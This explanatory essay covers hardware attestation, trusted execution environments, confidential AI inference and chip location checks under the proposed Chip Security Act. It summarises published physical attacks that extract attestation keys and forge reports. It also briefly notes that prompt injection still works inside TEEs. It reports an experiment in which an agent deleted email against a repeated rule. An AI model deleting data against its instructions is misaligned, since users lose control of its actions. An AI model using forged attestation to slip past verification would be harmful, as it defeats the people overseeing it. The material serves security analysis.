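The owner can still run anything on a machine that has the key. The key gives a check privilege only when another party has something the owner wants and releases it only to machines that prove what they are running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) gives the example of a manufacturer that sells devices containing a machine learning model and wants to hide the model from attackers, possibly including its own customers. The device can store the model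 encrypted, and the manufacturer's server sends the decryption key only after checking the device, so a customer who alters the software doesn't get the model. This method can't protect the safeguards in openly downloadable weights, because anyone who downloads the weights already has the whole model.

### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory loads a bootloader, which loads the operating system's kernel. With measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it. Unlike Secure Boot, which some games require, measured boot lets unapproved software start but records its hash.

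The record has to survive the software it describes. On a PC, a TPM keeps it in a register that software can't set directly. Software can only submit a new measurement *m*, and the chip then replaces the register's value *R* with

*R*′ = H(*R* ‖ *m*)

where H is a cryptographic hash function and ‖ means joining two strings of data. By the time an altered bootloader runs, its measurement is already in the register. To hide, it would have to find further measurements that bring the register back to the expected value, which would take an impossible amount of computation.

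The TPM records only what other components send it, so its record can be trusted only if the first piece of code to run can be trusted. Designers therefore put that code where the owner can't easily rewrite it. The record also describes software only as it was when it loaded. If an attacker breaks into the kernel later, the register still has its old value.

### Trusted execution environments

With measured boot alone, a remote party has to trust the whole kernel, which is far too big to meet Anderson's third requirement. A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes the host's kernel from the trusted computing base. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that the host operating system and hypervisor never have, and measures the code at launch.

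King and colleagues' rule about lower layers still holds, but the lowest layer is now the processor. The hypervisor can stop the protected virtual machine but shouldn't be able to read or alter it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes this as a separation between the company that runs the chip, the company that secures it and the customer who controls the data.

### One attestation exchange

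Suppose an AI company wants to run its model on a rented server without letting the server's operator copy the weights. The server already has the weights in encrypted form, and the company's key server has the decryption key. A separate verification service knows which software the company has approved. The exchange below follows one of the patterns that Birkholz and colleagues describe, with an encryption key added:

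1. The key server asks the verification service for a nonce, a random number that nobody can predict and that the service never reuses. The service sends one.
2. The key server passes the nonce to the protected virtual machine.
3. The virtual machine generates a new pair of encryption keys, one public and one private. It asks the processor for a report that contains the measurement of its software, the nonce and a hash of the public key. The processor's attestation key signs the report, and the virtual machine sends it to the key server with the public key.
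4. The key server forwards the report to the verification service.
5. The service checks that the signature leads back to the processor's manufacturer, that the nonce is the one it sent a moment ago, and that the measurement is on the approved list. It returns a result with an expiry time.
6. The key server checks that the public key matches the hash. It then encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it.

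The nonce stops the operator from replaying an old report made before someone changed the software. The service measures the delay on its own clock, so the machines don't have to agree on the time. The public key is meant to ensure that the secret goes to the machine that produced the report. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes protecting the intermediaries that pass requests to AI models, uses this technique. The technique is hard to implement correctly. SC Magazine UK reports that none of seven ways of tying a report to a connection stopped attackers from relaying a report from a different server.

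If every check passes, the company has evidence that a genuine processor launched the approved software, but that software could still be harmful. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* puts this as "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". A measurement is useful only if someone has audited the source code and can rebuild exactly the same program from it.

### Three attacks on server processors

In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed three physical attacks on the TEEs in Intel and AMD servers. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and a group at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail.

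| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to memory that Intel and AMD processors should protect |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An Intel SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Keys that let them forge SGX and TDX reports, and signing keys from inside an AMD protected virtual machine |

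The costs matter because people who relied on TEEs had often dismissed such attacks as feasible only for well-equipped laboratories. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, mention an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the WireTap researchers extracted the attestation key within 45 minutes.

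An attestation key is much more useful to an attacker than the contents of one machine's memory. An attacker who has the key can sign a report describing any software, and step 5 of the exchange will succeed even though no TEE is protecting anything. Chuang and colleagues attacked machines that had every update installed and counted as fully trusted. As with Blu-ray players, a stolen key can be revoked only after someone finds out which machine it came from, and KU Leuven warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

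Intel's early TEEs protected a small amount of memory on ordinary PCs. Server versions have to encrypt up to a terabyte. To make this practical, the makers chose a weaker form of encryption and gave up some protection against tampering, which created the weakness. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update, but it says some recent models have an optional integrity mode that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

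### Why "out of scope" matters

Neither company treats these attacks as flaws it has to fix, so the processor's casing is not a security boundary in the sense Microsoft uses for Windows. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) responded similarly to WireTap and Battering RAM, and kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025).

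Schneier objects that physical access is the threat these products are supposed to protect against. Rob Stubbs, a reader of Schneier's blog, replies that the products' main benefits are protecting data from malicious code on the same system and proving which software is running. Resisting physical attack would take anti-tamper mechanisms like those in the specialised devices that banks use to store keys.

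Both are right, but about different customers. A hospital that rents servers from a large cloud provider mostly worries about other customers, intruders and perhaps an administrator who logs in remotely, and a TEE helps against all of them. The provider could still send someone into the data centre with an interposer, but it would risk losing the contract and damaging its reputation.

An attacker who owns the machine already has the physical access and control of the operating system that TEE.fail requires. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, describes code in a TEE as protected from "even the hardware owner", which is more than Intel or AMD promises. Chuang and colleagues found several projects that had relied on this stronger protection, including BuilderNet, part of the system that assembles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. A dishonest operator could have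 read BuilderNet's secrets and traded ahead of its users without detection.

One response is to prove where the machine is. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that an ordinary report identifies the software but not the building the machine is in. Under a scheme from Intel, a cloud provider signs a statement that a particular machine is in its fleet, and the verifier compares that statement with an identifier in the report. According to Flashbots, which develops software for Ethereum, Google has a public registry for a similar check.

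This check should exclude a stranger with a server at home, but it doesn't restrain the cloud provider, because the proof depends on the provider's own records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that a dishonest data centre operator could remove an approved machine, and the machine would keep passing the check until the provider's statement expired or someone updated the inventory.

### Confidential computing for AI

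Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so a TEE in the main processor covers only part of the work. Nvidia's H100 was the first widely used GPU with a protected mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that this mode needs a TEE in the main processor and encrypts data travelling between that processor and the GPU. It doesn't encrypt the GPU's memory or the direct links between GPUs. According to the paper, the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

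On Blackwell systems, a remote party checks one report from the main processor and another from the GPU. The GPU releases the session keys only after both checks succeed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the model's weights, the user's prompts and the generated text as protected at every stage, but outsiders have trouble confirming this. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to reconstruct how Nvidia's system works because it is proprietary and highly complex.

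The combination is also no stronger than the main processor's report. Chuang and colleagues forged that report, then presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They passed the check while running AI software with no TEE protection.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software images for these servers in a public log, and the phone encrypts its request only for servers whose attested software appears there. Apple therefore can't secretly send one user's requests to a modified server, provided that the hardware correctly reports what software it is running. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach observe that Apple alone controls the manufacturing, the set-up and the checks on the running hardware, and that outsiders can't independently verify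 its hardware process. This reduces the number of companies users have to trust but makes them more dependent on Apple.

Most customers of hosted models can't verify which model answered them. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon both rent out protected machines, but neither offers attested answers through its main AI model service (Vertex AI and Bedrock, respectively). A customer who wants this proof has to run a model on rented protected hardware or find a smaller provider that offers it.

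### Proving that a rule was present

Attestation can cover more than the model, because the software in a TEE can add its own data to the signed report, such as a hash of the system prompt. An auditor could read a secret prompt once and publish its hash, and users could then check that the provider hadn't replaced the prompt. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies attestation to an AI system that assesses funding applications. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses it to show that an agent ran its guardrail, a check on the model's inputs or outputs.

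A provider can promise that its chatbot has a child safety prompt and then drop the prompt to save money, or serve a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Attestation would expose either change to anyone who checked.

Attestation doesn't affect whether the model follows the prompt. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, the agent sometimes deleted email just after the researchers had repeated the rule, and an attestation could have correctly confirmed that the rule was in the prompt. Prompt injection works as well inside a TEE as outside one, because the approved model reads the same hostile email.

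Proof that a filter ran is more useful if the filter is a short program with exact rules, because anyone who has read the program and checked its measurement knows what it will block. If the filter is a learned guard model, the measurement shows only that the model ran on the text, not that it classified it correctly.

### Location checks and usage limits on AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers still get some through. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the rules, has few resources for tracking chips across many countries and companies. Some lawmakers and researchers want to use the chips themselves to help enforce the rules.

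One method relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply 4 milliseconds after sending the number, the signal travelled for at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 400 km. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 600 km, which rules out mainland China, more than 1,500 km away. An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem further away.

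The method depends on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone with a copy could answer from a computer close to the server. TEE.fail reports extracting keys from Intel's processors but does not report extracting one from an Nvidia GPU. Still, a smuggler with thousands of valuable chips has more time and money than the researchers had. A smuggler can also leave the chips disconnected so that they never answer. Their silence would be a reason to investigate, but the chips would keep working.

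Usage limits would go further. In 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed chips with a security module that checks for a valid operating license and reduces performance without one. The conditional branch of this license check is in the hardware, so the customer can't edit it, unlike the customer in Chang and Atallah's case. The check could stop a smuggled chip from being useful, but only as long as the module withstands tampering by an owner with physical access to it.

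Location checks are closer to being used. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the delay-based method on H100s. A demonstration with cooperative owners shows that the timing works but doesn't test whether the check withstands people trying to defeat it.

### The Chip Security Act in late 2026

Eight U.S. House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), it would have required chipmakers to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them. The original text, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, gave the government 180 days to impose this requirement.

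The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, quotes a text that allows a year and accepts several kinds of mechanism, including location pings and periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would decide which to require, so the Act could pass without putting any new check into a chip. Rehman objects that periodic audits give smugglers time to move the evidence and argues that inspections should be unannounced.

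Supporters have tried to attach the bill to the annual defence policy act, which Congress almost always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reproduces a July report that the Senate's version of the act would include the bill. Negotiations were still under way in mid-November, and a final text was due in December.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

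Nvidia publicly objects on security grounds, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Customers can't repair a mechanism they can't remove, and a flaw in it would affect every chip of that type. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, answers that the text explicitly forbids such features. But the sentence it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch. Officials therefore couldn't use the Act to demand one, but the sentence doesn't prevent a maker from adding one.

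The CAIS Action Fund maintains that pings don't enable government surveillance. A delay measurement reveals only the chip's rough distance, not what it is computing. But customers would have to trust the maker's assurance that the firmware sends nothing else, much as players do with anti-cheat drivers.

The objection about control is the hardest to answer. Whoever can sign the chip's firmware can change what the mechanism does, so a chip that only reports its location today might enforce a usage limit after an update. Foreign customers would have to rely on an American company and its government not to make such changes. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that the chips had them. Supporters reply that without location checks the government must either block more sales, which helps Chinese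 competitors, or accept more smuggling. That is a fair argument for a check that only reports location, but a weaker one for usage limits, which would give foreign buyers a much better reason to choose other suppliers.

### Which adversary each mechanism addresses

Like antivirus software, hardware protection is strongest against hostile software on a machine whose owner is honest. Against a hostile owner, it makes attacks more expensive, though some still cost less than $1,000.

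| Mechanism | Hostile software, honest owner | Hostile owner |
|---|---|---|
| Measured boot with attestation | Reveals altered startup software, but not a later break-in | Keeps secrets from an altered machine unless the owner attacks the hardware |
| Trusted execution environment | Protects against other software, including the host's kernel and hypervisor | Blocks attacks through software; makers exclude physical ones |
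| Proof that a cloud provider owns the machine | Adds little | Excludes owners outside the provider's fleet, but not the provider |
| Attested system prompt or filter | Doesn't stop prompt injection or jailbreaks | Reveals that an operator has removed or replaced it |
| Location check on a chip | Not designed for this | Reveals a moved or silent chip, but doesn't disable it |
| Usage limit on a chip | Not designed for this | Restricts the chip until someone defeats the security module |
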